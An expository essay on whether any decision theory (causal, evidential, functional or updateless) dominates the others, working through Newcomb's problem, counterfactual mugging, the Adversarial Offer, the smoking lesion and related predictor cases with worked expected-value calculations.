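# Does any decision theory dominate the others? Comparing decision theories when payoffs depend on predictions and copies

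## The theories and what dominance between them would mean

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and values, when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. Economists, statisticians and philosophers broadly agree on the method for everyday choices. They disagree about cases where something in the agent's surroundings, such as a skilled predictor, a computer simulation or an exact duplicate deciding in another room, can foresee the agent's choice and respond in advance. The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick brought into print in 1969. Neal (2026) notes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that fifty-seven years of debate since then have not produced a consensus.

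Four theories are central to that debate, some of which grew out of it: causal decision theory (CDT), evidential decision theory (EDT), functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT). Defenders of a theory often present problems in which its followers do better than followers of the others. It is much harder to find out whether any one theory does at least as well as the rest in every problem, or in every problem that should count.

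### Acts, states and policies

In the standard model, an agent chooses among several acts without knowing which of several states the world is in. The act and the state together determine an outcome, and the agent's utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good the agent judges it to be. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability of each state.

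A street vendor must load her cart with either umbrellas or sunglasses, and she puts the chance of rain at 30%. Umbrellas bring in $200 on a wet day and $20 on a dry one; sunglasses bring in $10 on a wet day and $120 on a dry one. If every extra dollar is worth the same to her, umbrellas have an expected utility of 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 20 = 74 and sunglasses 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 120 = 87, so she should load the sunglasses.

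Now suppose the vendor hears a forecast before she acts. The forecaster predicts rain on 30% of days, and it does rain on 80% of those days. The vendor can now follow a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every situation she might observe. With two forecasts and two acts, there are four possible policies. The best one, umbrellas after a wet forecast and sunglasses after a dry one, earns her $126.60 a day on average.

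She can reach that policy in two ways. She can compare all four policies in January using her prior, the probabilities she holds before hearing any forecast. Or she can wait for each morning's forecast, revise her probability of rain and pick the better act for that day. Both methods lead to the same behaviour because what she does after a wet forecast doesn't affect what she earns after a dry one. In some of the problems on which the theories disagree, what an agent does after one observation does affect what it earns after another.

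### Four ways of weighing the states

The vendor's stock neither influences the weather nor is a sign of it, so she can use the same 30% for both acts. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Evidential and Causal Decision*, a chapter of lecture notes, explains that the simple sum works only if the states are independent of the acts, and that the two older theories split over the kind of independence required, which is probabilistic for EDT and causal for CDT.

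The same split shows up if one leaves the states alone and varies the probability instead. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, write EDT, CDT and FDT this way, as one sum with three different probabilities in it, and UDT fits the pattern with a small change. Let P be the prior, x what the agent has observed, s a state, and u(a, s) the utility of act a in state s. Let F be the agent's decision procedure, regarded as a function from observations to acts, and π a policy. The agent then maximises:

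- EDT, over acts: Σₛ P(s | x, a) · u(a, s)
- CDT, over acts: Σₛ P(s | x, do(a)) · u(a, s)
- FDT, over acts: Σₛ P(s | do(F(x) = a)) · u(a, s)
- UDT, over policies: Σₛ P(s | do(F = π)) · u(π, s)

An EDT agent treats her own act as evidence about the state of the world. When she evaluates an act a, she weights each state by the probability she would assign to it on learning that she had done a.

The "do" in CDT's sum comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs. To evaluate a, a CDT agent imagines her act being set to a from outside. Everything causally downstream changes to match, and everything else stays the same, including any earlier facts that usually go along with doing a.

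Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, keep the intervention but apply it to the output of a function. Two working calculators will give the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other. An FDT agent likewise treats her decision as the output of a function that her brain computes and that somebody else may be computing too. When she imagines a different decision, she imagines every computation of that function coming out differently. This requires her to reason about a logical impossibility, because a fixed function cannot return a different output for the same input. Yudkowsky and Soares offer no general method for doing so. Their equation takes a map of the relevant dependencies as an input, and they consider constructing such maps perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

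The observation x also plays a different part. EDT and CDT agents condition on it, which removes every state that x rules out. An FDT agent uses x only to pick out which output of F she is setting, and her sum still covers states in which she would never have observed x. (In those states her act is whatever F returns for some other observation, so u(a, s) has to mean the utility of s when F answers x with a.)

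UDT predates the published version of FDT and started from a different question. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asked what an algorithm should output if it had access to its own source code and cared how certain programs ran, some of which call the algorithm itself. In his answer, the algorithm does not explicitly update on observations. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the optimal agent as the one with the best mapping from observations to acts, as judged by its prior beliefs. For the probabilities, Dai relied on a "mathematical intuition" that somehow estimates how the programs would run given each output, and he listed the handling of such logical uncertainty as an open problem. Writing the probabilities as P(s | do(F = π)) does not solve that problem.

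McAllister (2011) distinguishes two versions of updateless decision theory in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. The original algorithm picks an output for the single input it has received. The revision, UDT1.1, ranks whole input-output mappings before looking at any input, then uses the best one to look up its output. The difference matters when several copies need to coordinate. Suppose that two copies of an agent sit in rooms marked 1 and 2, and each gets $10 if they press buttons of different colours. A copy that considers only its own room number has no more reason to press red than green, and if both copies break the tie in the same way, neither gets the money. The policy "red in room 1, green in room 2" earns both copies the $10, but an agent will find it only by comparing policies.

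Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they too prefer a version of FDT that chooses among policies. That version is hard to tell apart from UDT. But they use the act-by-act version for every example in the paper.

### Newcomb's problem

A chooser faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already examined her and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that she would take that box alone. It is right 90% of the time.

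Neal states conditions that most tellings of the problem leave out. The chooser has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. The predictor is equally reliable with people who take one box and people who take two. And given her choice, nothing the chooser knows about herself (that she hated her decision theory course, for instance) should change how likely she thinks it is that the prediction is correct. The last condition matters in Neal's example of a contestant whom the predictor asked only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy. If she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides, and the predictor's general record no longer applies to her.

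Under EDT, given that she takes one box, the chance of a full box is 90%, so one-boxing is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. Given that she takes both, the chance of a full box is 10%, so two-boxing is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. An EDT agent therefore takes one box, and would do so whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

A CDT agent reasons that her act cannot affect what is already in the opaque box, so she uses the same credence p that the box is full when evaluating each act. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × p and two-boxing $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more at every value of p, so she takes both boxes.

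Schwarz's point about independence explains how two sums over the same boxes can part so widely. The payoffs can be laid out by what the box contains or by whether the predictor got it right:

| | Box full | Box empty | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The box's contents are causally independent of the act but correlated with it, so CDT's simple sum runs over the two left-hand columns. The predictor has the same 90% chance of being right under either act, so EDT's simple sum can run over the two right-hand columns, again giving $900,000 and $101,000. A CDT agent cannot use those columns, because once the box has been filled or left empty, her choice causally determines whether the prediction was right.

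FDT's recommendation depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor models the chooser's reasoning, its output varies with F in her imagined scenarios, so her two totals match EDT's and she takes one box. The problem includes no prior observation, so a policy amounts to a single act and a UDT agent does the same. But Levinstein and Soares describe a predictor that bases its prediction on eye colour, in a world where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes because she sees no link between her procedure and the prediction.

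One-boxers facing a good predictor usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand, but philosophers dispute whether that counts against two-boxing. Schwarz, for example, thinks that rational choosers can foreseeably end up poorer than irrational ones.

### Copies of the agent

The predictor in Newcomb's problem holds something like a copy of the chooser, which Yudkowsky and Soares call a "twin" inside the predictor's mind. A counterfactual copy of an agent is any prediction, simulation or duplicate whose choice affects the agent's payoff, even if the copy makes that choice in a situation that never occurs. These copies vary considerably in how much of the agent they reproduce.

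In the weakest case, the other party only predicts the agent's choice. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine an artificial agent in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. Both sides get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other side 0. Suppose that the programmers do whatever they expect the agent to do. The agent's expected payoff is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 conditional on cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 conditional on defecting. With the programmers' move held fixed, however, defecting always yields 1 more. This is the same conflict as in Newcomb's problem, and it requires neither perfect prediction nor a full copy of the agent.

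Neal argues that near-perfect prediction of a human chooser would require simulating her thoughts, and that on a functionalist view of the mind (roughly, that the right processing suffices for experience) the simulated chooser would be conscious and unable to tell that she was not the real one. If the chooser gives even odds to being the simulation, then taking one box has a 50% chance of causing the predictor to put in $1,000,000, and a 50% chance of forgoing $1,000. A CDT agent would therefore take one box, provided she cares what the real participant takes home. Neal concludes that CDT gives the right answer in both cases, which is to take two boxes against any predictor that could be built today and one box against a simulator. An advocate of FDT will see this as a concession, since the one-boxing now comes from the chooser's uncertainty about whether she is the simulation.

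The remaining kind of copy exists in a branch of events that did not occur. In counterfactual mugging, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* traces to a March 2009 post by Vladimir Nesov, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. When the coin lands heads, the agent deciding whether to pay is also deciding what a prediction of her would have been worth had it landed tails.

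### From acts to theories

In the ordinary sense, one act dominates another if it is never worse and is better in at least one state. Two-boxing dominates one-boxing in this sense when the states are the contents of the box. Yudkowsky and Soares show why it doesn't follow that CDT dominates EDT, even in this problem. Comparing acts state by state requires first deciding what to hold fixed while the act varies, and the theories differ on what that should be. A dominance argument between acts therefore assumes the theory it is meant to support. Switching from one box to two gains $1,000 if the contents of the box are held fixed, but loses $799,000 on average if the link between the chooser's procedure and the prediction is held fixed instead.

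Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes a similar point about expected values. EDT and CDT agents maximise quantities that evaluate acts, and neither quantity refers to the theory that led the agent to the act. Comparing theories requires one score that applies to the followers of all of them. Sjölander proposes taking the viewpoint of a policy-maker who could set everybody's decision theory, perhaps through education, and asks which choice would give the population the highest average utility.

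In Newcomb's problem, this score depends on how much more likely a two-boxing prediction would be if everyone held CDT instead of EDT. The usual story doesn't specify this increase in probability, Δ. CDT scores higher exactly when Δ is below $1,000 / $1,000,000, or 0.001. If the predictor stays 90% accurate whichever theory people hold, Δ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and EDT scores $799,000 higher. A predictor that relies on age, sex and schooling may have an excellent record in the existing population, but its predictions wouldn't change if people changed theories, so Δ is 0 and CDT scores $1,000 higher. Most claims about who gets rich in Newcomb's problem assume the first kind of predictor.

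Once there is a score, dominance between theories is easy to define. Let C be a class of problems and let σ(T, D) be the score of theory T in problem D. Theory T weakly dominates T′ over C if σ(T, D) ≥ σ(T′, D) for every D in C, with a strict inequality for at least one. It strongly dominates T′ if the inequality is strict for every D in C. A top theory over C scores at least as high as every rival in every problem in C. (More than one theory can be at the top, if their scores are equal throughout.)

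None of the four theories strongly dominates another. Yudkowsky and Soares prove that the sums for EDT, CDT and FDT are equal whenever the act causes all of its correlations with the rest of the world, except its correlation with the agent's own decision procedure. The vendor without a forecast meets this condition, and followers of all four theories load the sunglasses and expect $87. One such problem in the class is enough to rule out strong dominance between any two of them. Even a theory that always picks the worst act avoids being strongly dominated if the class includes a problem with only one available act. The failure of strong dominance is therefore no evidence about the merits of any theory. The remaining questions are whether any of the theories weakly dominates another, and whether one weakly dominates all the others.

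People run these two questions together more often than they should. Consider the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent. A textbook EDT agent abstains, since lighting up would be bad news about the lesion, and a CDT agent smokes. Writing b for the expected value of abstaining, and assuming a Newcomb predictor that keeps its accuracy, the scores are:

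| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | $900,000 | b |
| CDT | $101,000 | b + $1,000 |
| FDT | $900,000 | b + $1,000 |

EDT and CDT each win somewhere, so neither weakly dominates the other, but a third theory could still dominate both. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a person could beat both by switching between them as the occasion demands, and they offer FDT as a single rule with that result. FDT weakly dominates both older theories over this class of two problems. The example is less secure than it looks in the table, because some defenders of EDT deny that its followers would abstain, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the smoking lesion badly confused. Even if the example fails, it remains possible for a third theory to dominate two that don't dominate each other.

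"No theory is best" is a stronger claim, because it requires every theory under consideration to lose to some rival in some problem of the class. This is easy to satisfy if the class is unrestricted. Suppose one mind reader pays $1,000,000 only to followers of EDT, and another pays the same only to followers of CDT. An agent that switches between the theories follows neither, so it gets nothing from either mind reader. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the consequence: "No one decision theory outperforms all others in all settings". They hope instead for a top theory over the narrower class of fair problems, whose payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do and not on which theory it holds. They report that they have been unable to construct a fair problem that FDT loses. That is some evidence for FDT, but a single counterexample would show that it isn't the top theory, so establishing that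 it is takes an argument that covers the whole class.

If a class has no top theory, it may still have several undominated ones. Each of these loses in some cases, but no single rival beats it in every case. Showing that a theory is undominated therefore falls far short of showing that one ought to follow it.

### What a comparison has to fix

Nobody can check the claim that FDT dominates CDT, or that nothing dominates CDT, until its author has said which problems count. Saying "fair problems" is not enough, because different theories define fairness differently. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* defines the fair class for an updateless theory as the problems in which the payoff depends on the agent's behaviour given any observation at all. For a theory whose followers update, the payoff must depend only on behaviour given the observation the agent actually made. Counterfactual mugging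 belongs only to the wider, updateless class. Yudkowsky and Soares also restrict their claim for FDT to agents who understand the situation they are in. Without some such restriction, the followers of any theory could do better than others because of a lucky mistake.

Comparing the theories also requires a defined measure of performance. Sjölander complains that authors, including Levinstein and Soares, often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining performance. Possible measures include the money an agent ends up with, its average over many repetitions, and the policy-maker's population average. Philosophers disagree over whether any of these is neutral between the theories.

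Finally, anyone comparing the theories has to choose when to score the agents. Before the coin toss in counterfactual mugging, with a predictor that makes no mistakes, an agent disposed to pay expects 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and an agent disposed to refuse expects $0. The payer is therefore $4,950 ahead if the agents are scored ex ante, before they have observed anything, but $100 behind if they are scored ex post, after the coin has landed heads.

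## Problems in which causal or evidential reasoners foreseeably lose money

In Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, evidentialists (people who follow EDT) average $900,000 and causalists (people who follow CDT) average $101,000. Causalists know this and deny that it counts against them. Several philosophers have looked for problems in which that denial is harder to defend, and have found some that are awkward for causalists and others that are awkward for evidentialists.

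### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers sometimes ask two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), Wells frames this taunt as an inference to the best explanation. Evidentialists foreseeably end up richer than causalists, and the best explanation is supposed to be that evidentialists choose rationally and causalists don't. Wells avoids a shorter version of the argument, which assumes that a choice is rational if it maximises expected return. That premise begs the question against causalists, because "expected return" here means the average return conditional on the choice, which is exactly what an EDT agent maximises.

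In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), David Lewis replies for the two-boxers that they never had any choice about the million. Their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose, so they could only take the thousand or leave it. Following Allan Gibbard and William Harper, he argues that a good predictor of behaviour who wants to reward irrational people can make them rich, so their wealth doesn't show that they chose well.

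Wells illustrates the reply with a problem he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the opaque box contains the million if an observer judged yesterday that the chooser has blue eyes. Blue-eyed Blue takes one box every month and usually makes $1,000,000. Green-eyed Green takes both and usually makes $1,000. Even an evidentialist agrees that Blue should take both boxes, because she already knows her eye colour and learns nothing more about the opaque box from her choice. Blue is richer than Green because of her eyes, even though she gives up $1,000 each time by taking only one box. Wells thinks that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are rich for the same kind of reason, because they tend to have whatever brain feature the predictor scans for.

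The two cases differ in that, in Newcomb's problem, the choice is still evidence about what is in the box when the agent makes it, while in Bluecomb it isn't. Evidentialists think this difference is decisive. Causalists think it is irrelevant because the choice doesn't put any money in the box in either case.

Arif Ahmed, a prominent defender of EDT, has answered the reply in two ways. Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?* discusses the answer in Ahmed's 2014 book. Ahmed grants that a two-boxer gets more than she would have got by taking one box, whatever the opaque box holds. But he considers this beside the point, because people who attend to such facts consistently do worse than people who ignore them. Schwarz disagrees, because he thinks practical rationality is about making the best of one's situation.

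The other answer concerns what it takes to lack an opportunity. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, borrows an example from the debate about free will. A neurosurgeon, Black, has hidden a chip in the brain of a voter, Jones, who can't decide to vote for McCain unless a certain neural pattern occurs first. If the chip detects the pattern, Black steps in and makes Jones vote for Obama. The pattern never occurs, and Jones votes for Obama unprompted. Philosophers who use such examples typically say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

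Ahmed then replaces the votes with money. Button O pays Jones $1,000 and button M pays nothing. But if the chip detects the brain pattern that has to precede a decision to press M, Black adds $1,000,000 whichever button Jones presses. This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing M corresponds to one-boxing. Jones can press M, and by the reasoning about the election he has no opportunity to press M without getting the million, so he has an opportunity to get the million. A causalist who objects that Jones, whose brain never showed the pattern, would have got nothing by pressing M should also say that the original Jones could have voted for McCain.

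*Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2019) presents the dispute as a conversation between two game-show contestants, the evidentialist Erica and the causalist Chloe. Erica agrees that a comparison of riches is fair only between people who face the same choice, which for her means the same options, evidence, relevant probabilities and values. Chloe also wants to equalise the contents of the boxes, by asking how Erica's strategy would do against the predictions Chloe faces. Erica objects that this can't be fair when both players are predictable, because if the strategy changes and the predictions stay the same, the predictor is no longer reliable about the new strategy.

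She supports this with a game of two envelopes. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor, which is 90% reliable, expected the player to take Y, and otherwise nothing. Erica takes Y and makes $20 every time. To Chloe, X looks better whenever she leans towards Y, and Y looks better when she leans strongly towards X. The two look equally good when she is seven-eighths likely to take X, and if she plays that way, she averages $11.25. Chloe can't say that the larger sum was out of her reach, because envelope Y held $20 whatever the predictor had done.

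Chloe eventually gives up the idea that rational people get richer, even in the long run. She decides to judge the rationality of a choice by how much money it makes compared with what the alternative would have made against the same predictions. By that measure, taking X falls short by $10 a round, since it averages $10 when Y would have paid $20, and taking Y falls short by $70, since it pays $20 when X would have averaged $90. She therefore prefers X and accepts that it will leave her poorer.

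### A seller who predicts the buyer

Chloe still makes a profit, but in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) wanted a problem in which a causalist gives away money she could have kept by leaving. Newcomb's problem doesn't qualify, because a causalist who expects the opaque box to be empty won't pay more to play than the $1,000 she expects to win.

In the Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time. The buyer knows all this, and he cannot randomize his choice in a way the seller couldn't predict.

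An EDT agent reasons that if he buys a box, there is a 25% chance that it holds $3. Its expected value is then $0.75, so he would lose $0.25 on average by paying the $1 price. He therefore declines, as does an FDT agent.

A CDT agent values each box by the probability that it already contains money, without adjusting this for his own choice. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ his probability that she predicted no purchase. These sum to 1. Box 1 is full unless the seller predicted he would buy it, so its chance of being full is p₀ + p₂, and the chance for box 2 is p₀ + p₁. The two chances add up to 2p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is ½ or more. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him and costs $1, so he buys a box and expects to gain at least $0.50.

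In fact he loses $0.25 on average, like anyone else who buys. Once he has paid, he will agree with that estimate, because his purchase is then evidence about what the seller predicted.

The causalist could still object that $0.25 is only an expected loss, and that what counts as expected is in dispute. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier decision. On Monday, after the seller has made her prediction, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday, and a CDT buyer treats his Tuesday choice like any other uncertain event. He foresees that he will buy a box and that it will probably be empty, so he expects to lose $0.25 if the sale goes ahead. He therefore pays the $0.20, a certain loss that he could have avoided by refusing both offers.

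The causal reasoner loses money because of the prospect of buying on Tuesday, not because of a mistake in his reasoning on Monday. An evidentialist who knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay to cancel.

A causalist might answer that nobody can predict him well enough, and Neal raises the possibility that the offer can't be set up. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the seller needs little accuracy. If she is right 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. The causalist will still value one of them at $1.01 or more, but the box he buys will be worth 0.49 × $2.02 on average, just under 99 cents. Most people are at least that predictable. One online rock-paper-scissors program had won 61% more often than it lost over some 2.2 million rounds. A seller who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict its purchases perfectly.

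A buyer could do better by letting a coin that the seller can't predict pick the box, since he would then find $3 half the time. But under orthodox CDT, tossing a coin is never strictly better than buying the box that looks best. And if the seller empties both boxes whenever he sees the buyer reach for a coin, the buyer will go back to choosing without one.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, thinks that a good version of CDT wouldn't permit the purchase. On the version he prefers, an option has to look best at the moment of choice, given what the agent then believes about the prediction. If the buyer settles on box 1, he should expect to find the money in box 2, and if he settles on buying nothing, he should expect to find it in both. No option still looks best once he has settled on it, so he should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end,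 the buyer makes a profit and does better than the evidentialist. If she can foresee it, Schwarz finds declining intuitively better than buying, though he could understand someone who said that the norms of rationality give no guidance in that case.

Oesterheld and Conitzer mention another repair, in which a causalist could use several probability distributions and judge each option by the one least favourable to it. Such a causalist would buy neither box but would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. So although they call the offer a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT, it doesn't defeat every theory that recommends two-boxing.

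Schwarz also discusses a problem from Gallow that is harder to solve by staying undecided. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one (A for B, B for C, C for A). A predictor has put nothing in the box it expects her to end up with, $100 in the next one along, and a $100 debt in the third. Suppose she holds A. If she expects to keep it, B probably contains $100 and A nothing. If she expects to swap, B probably contains nothing and A the debt. In both cases B looks $100 better than A, so a CDT agent pays the $60. She will probably end up with an empty box and lose $60, while an EDT agent keeps the first box and breaks even.

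Schwarz concedes that this is odd but compares it to Newcomb's problem. The predictor leaves a causalist with a debt and an evidentialist with an empty box, so the evidentialist had the better deal. This is the equal-opportunity reply again, but here the causalist needs it to excuse an actual loss.

### Paying not to see a light

Lewis doubted that causalists could ever use the same taunt against evidentialists. Suppose a predictor announces that it will reward whichever choice is irrational by EDT's standard. If the reward is large and the announcement credible, an EDT agent has good reason to make that choice, so it is no longer irrational by her standard, which contradicts the setup. Wells avoids this contradiction by giving the agent two decisions and having a fair coin, rather than a predictor, determine what is in the box.

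In his Newcomb Coin Toss, a box contains a cheque for $6,000 if the coin landed heads and an invoice for $4,000 if it landed tails. The agent can buy the box for $3,000 or take the same box for free. Obviously she should take it for free. But after the coin toss, a predictor forecast whether she would buy, and then set a light:

- If the box holds the cheque and the predictor expected her to take it for free, the light is on.
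- If the box holds the invoice and the predictor expected her to buy, the light is off.
- In the other two cases the predictor tossed another fair coin to set the light.

The agent can either look at the light for free before she decides about the box or pay $2,000 to decide without looking.

Before she looks, her choice tells her nothing about the box. Once she has seen the light, it does, because the light depends on both the box and the prediction. Suppose that the predictor is perfect and the light is on. If she buys, the predictor expected it, and the only way for the light to be on is that the box holds the cheque. If she takes the box for free, the light would be on for certain with a cheque and half the time with an invoice, so the chance of a cheque is two-thirds. With the light off, the same reasoning gives a one-third chance of a cheque if she buys and no chance if she doesn't.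 An EDT agent's expected values are therefore:

| | Buy for $3,000 | Take for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Without looking | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

If she looks, she will buy the box whatever the light shows. She can work this out in advance, when she thinks that buying is a mistake that will cost her $3,000. So she pays the $2,000 fee to keep herself from looking, takes the box for free and averages −$1,000. A CDT agent takes the box for free whatever the light shows, because that saves her $3,000 regardless of what the box holds. She has no reason to pay the fee and averages +$1,000.

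Wells's calculations use a predictor that is 99% reliable. With the light on, an EDT agent then expects about $2,900 from buying the box and $2,700 from taking it for free. With the light off, the figures are about −$3,700 and −$3,900. The final averages are still −$1,000 and +$1,000, since the coin alone determines what the box holds. But the case needs a very accurate predictor. With these payoffs, an EDT agent who faced a predictor less than about 97% accurate would take the box for free whether the light was on or off, and would have no reason to pay the fee.

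The evidentialist can't say here that the causalist had better boxes, because both find the cheque half the time. She might say instead that she loses only because she can't commit in advance. If she could commit at the start to looking and then taking the box for free, she would, and she would also average +$1,000. Wells answers that the causalist can't commit in advance either and doesn't lose, so this inability can't explain the gap between them.

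Ahmed gives a different defence in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020). He denies that Wells has described a single decision problem in which the evidentialist does worse. He distinguishes four problems in the example and argues that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each. As Weatherson reports the objection in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), the evidentialist knows at the first stage that she will follow EDT at the second, and the causalist knows that she will follow CDT. They therefore have different evidence about what will happen if they look at the light, so they don't face the same decision problem.

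Weatherson doubts that evidentialists can consistently use this defence. The two agents in Newcomb's problem also have different beliefs about their situation, since the one-boxer thinks that the opaque box contains a million and the two-boxer thinks that it is empty. If that kind of difference makes a comparison unfair, evidentialists must set aside both Wells's example and their own favourite, Newcomb's problem.

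He also offers a game in which the difference doesn't arise. A Chooser sees how a fair coin landed and announces "Up" or "Down". A Demon who hasn't seen the coin then guesses how it landed. The Demon predicted the Chooser's strategy almost perfectly before the game began, and tosses a coin of its own if the announcement is no help. The Chooser's payoffs are:

| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
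|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone says "Up". After tails, an EDT agent says "Down", since the Demon will have predicted this and will guess correctly, which pays her 44. Her announcements always reveal how the coin landed, so she gets only 40 after heads and averages 42 overall. Under Gallow's version of CDT, a Chooser with the same beliefs after tails says "Up" instead. The Demon then learns nothing about the coin and has to guess, so this Chooser averages 220 after heads and 34 after tails, or 127 overall.

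Weatherson concludes that evidentialists can't coherently appeal to average riches, not that Gallow's theory is better. Such arguments favour one theory or the other depending on numbers that don't affect either theory's advice at the point where they disagree. If the payoff of 400 were below 60, for example, neither agent would choose differently, but the evidentialist would be richer on average.

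### Smoking and a red light

The smoking lesion problem, the oldest objection to EDT, doesn't involve a predictor. Suppose cancer is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000, and learning that she smokes would raise her probability of cancer by 20 percentage points. A textbook EDT agent then counts smoking as $199,000 worse than abstaining, even though smoking is harmless and worth $1,000 to her. If a whole population adopted EDT and stopped smoking, it would have as much cancer as before and miss out on the pleasure of smoking.

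Many evidentialists deny that they would abstain from smoking. The lesion leads people to smoke by making them want to, and an agent deciding whether to smoke can notice that desire. Once she has noticed this "tickle", she already has the evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking adds nothing to it. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, traces a more general form of the reply to Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey. Eells assumed that any common cause of a rational agent's act and the state of the world must work through her beliefs and desires. If she knows those, her act can't be further evidence of the cause, and EDT and CDT agree.

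The general reply also applies to Newcomb's problem, which many evidentialists would not want. If it works there, an EDT agent takes both boxes and no longer has the $799,000 advantage.

Deliberation may not lead an evidential reasoner to take both boxes, though. Brian Skyrms modelled an agent who revises her probability of two-boxing as she deliberates, moving towards whichever act currently looks better. He assumed that the surer she is of what she will do, the less evidence her act gives her about the prediction. If she starts undecided, she moves towards one-boxing. But once the million is only 0.001 more likely given one-boxing than given two-boxing, the two options are worth the same to her, and her probability stops changing before she has ruled out either. Huttegger replaces one of Skyrms's assumptions and gets models in which the agent does reach two-boxing. He argues that causal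 and evidential theory still conflict when an agent expects to carry out her decisions imperfectly.

*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) presents a case to which the tickle defense does not apply. John's captors have tossed a fair coin. They will release him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. First he spends two rounds in a cell with a light. In each round, the light is red with probability 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads, and otherwise it is green. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later round shows red too. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red. He now sees a red light.

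If John is someone who doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he is someone who pays, he may be in the second round and looking at a light he rigged himself, so red is weaker evidence of tails. Isaacs and Levinstein work out the figures for a version in which one light is bright and the other dim, which avoids disputes about how to reason when two experiences are exactly alike. In that version, the chance of torture is about 86.7% given that he pays and 90% given that he doesn't. An EDT agent who cares much more about torture than about a dollar will therefore pay.

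People who pay get tortured as often as people who don't. Paying only makes them see more red lights, so each red light is weaker evidence of torture. A CDT agent keeps the dollar, and so does an FDT agent, since John's decision procedure doesn't affect the coin. The tickle defense doesn't help because the evidence comes from what John actually does, and no feeling he could notice beforehand would replace it. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that EDT would plausibly give a different answer if it required a choice to look best even assuming one will make it, but they doubt this requirement is sound.

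John's case is better evidence than Wells's coin toss for comparing EDT with CDT, because it involves no predictor and John pays only for a more comfortable belief, not to stop himself from making a bad decision later.

### What each side must accept

A causalist who keeps the orthodox theory has to accept that rational people can foreseeably lose money in a game they were free to refuse. She can explain the loss as Chloe does, by separating the wealth people create from the wealth they end up with. But then she can't treat the causalist's profit in Newcomb Coin Toss as proof that CDT is right. If she changes the theory to avoid losing money to the seller, she has to say which causal theory she now holds. Weatherson sorts current causal theories into four families, which disagree about cases where whichever of two options the predictor expected is the better one.

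An evidentialist has to accept either that her own losses count against her or that foreseeable riches don't settle which theory is better. Schwarz thinks the argument from riches always begs the question, because it depends on when two people count as facing the same choice. He would say they do when everything outside their control is the same, including what is in the boxes, and two-boxers then do better. Ahmed instead holds fixed the agents' information, and by that standard one-boxers do better. Schwarz admits he has no neutral argument for his criterion, and says Ahmed has none either.

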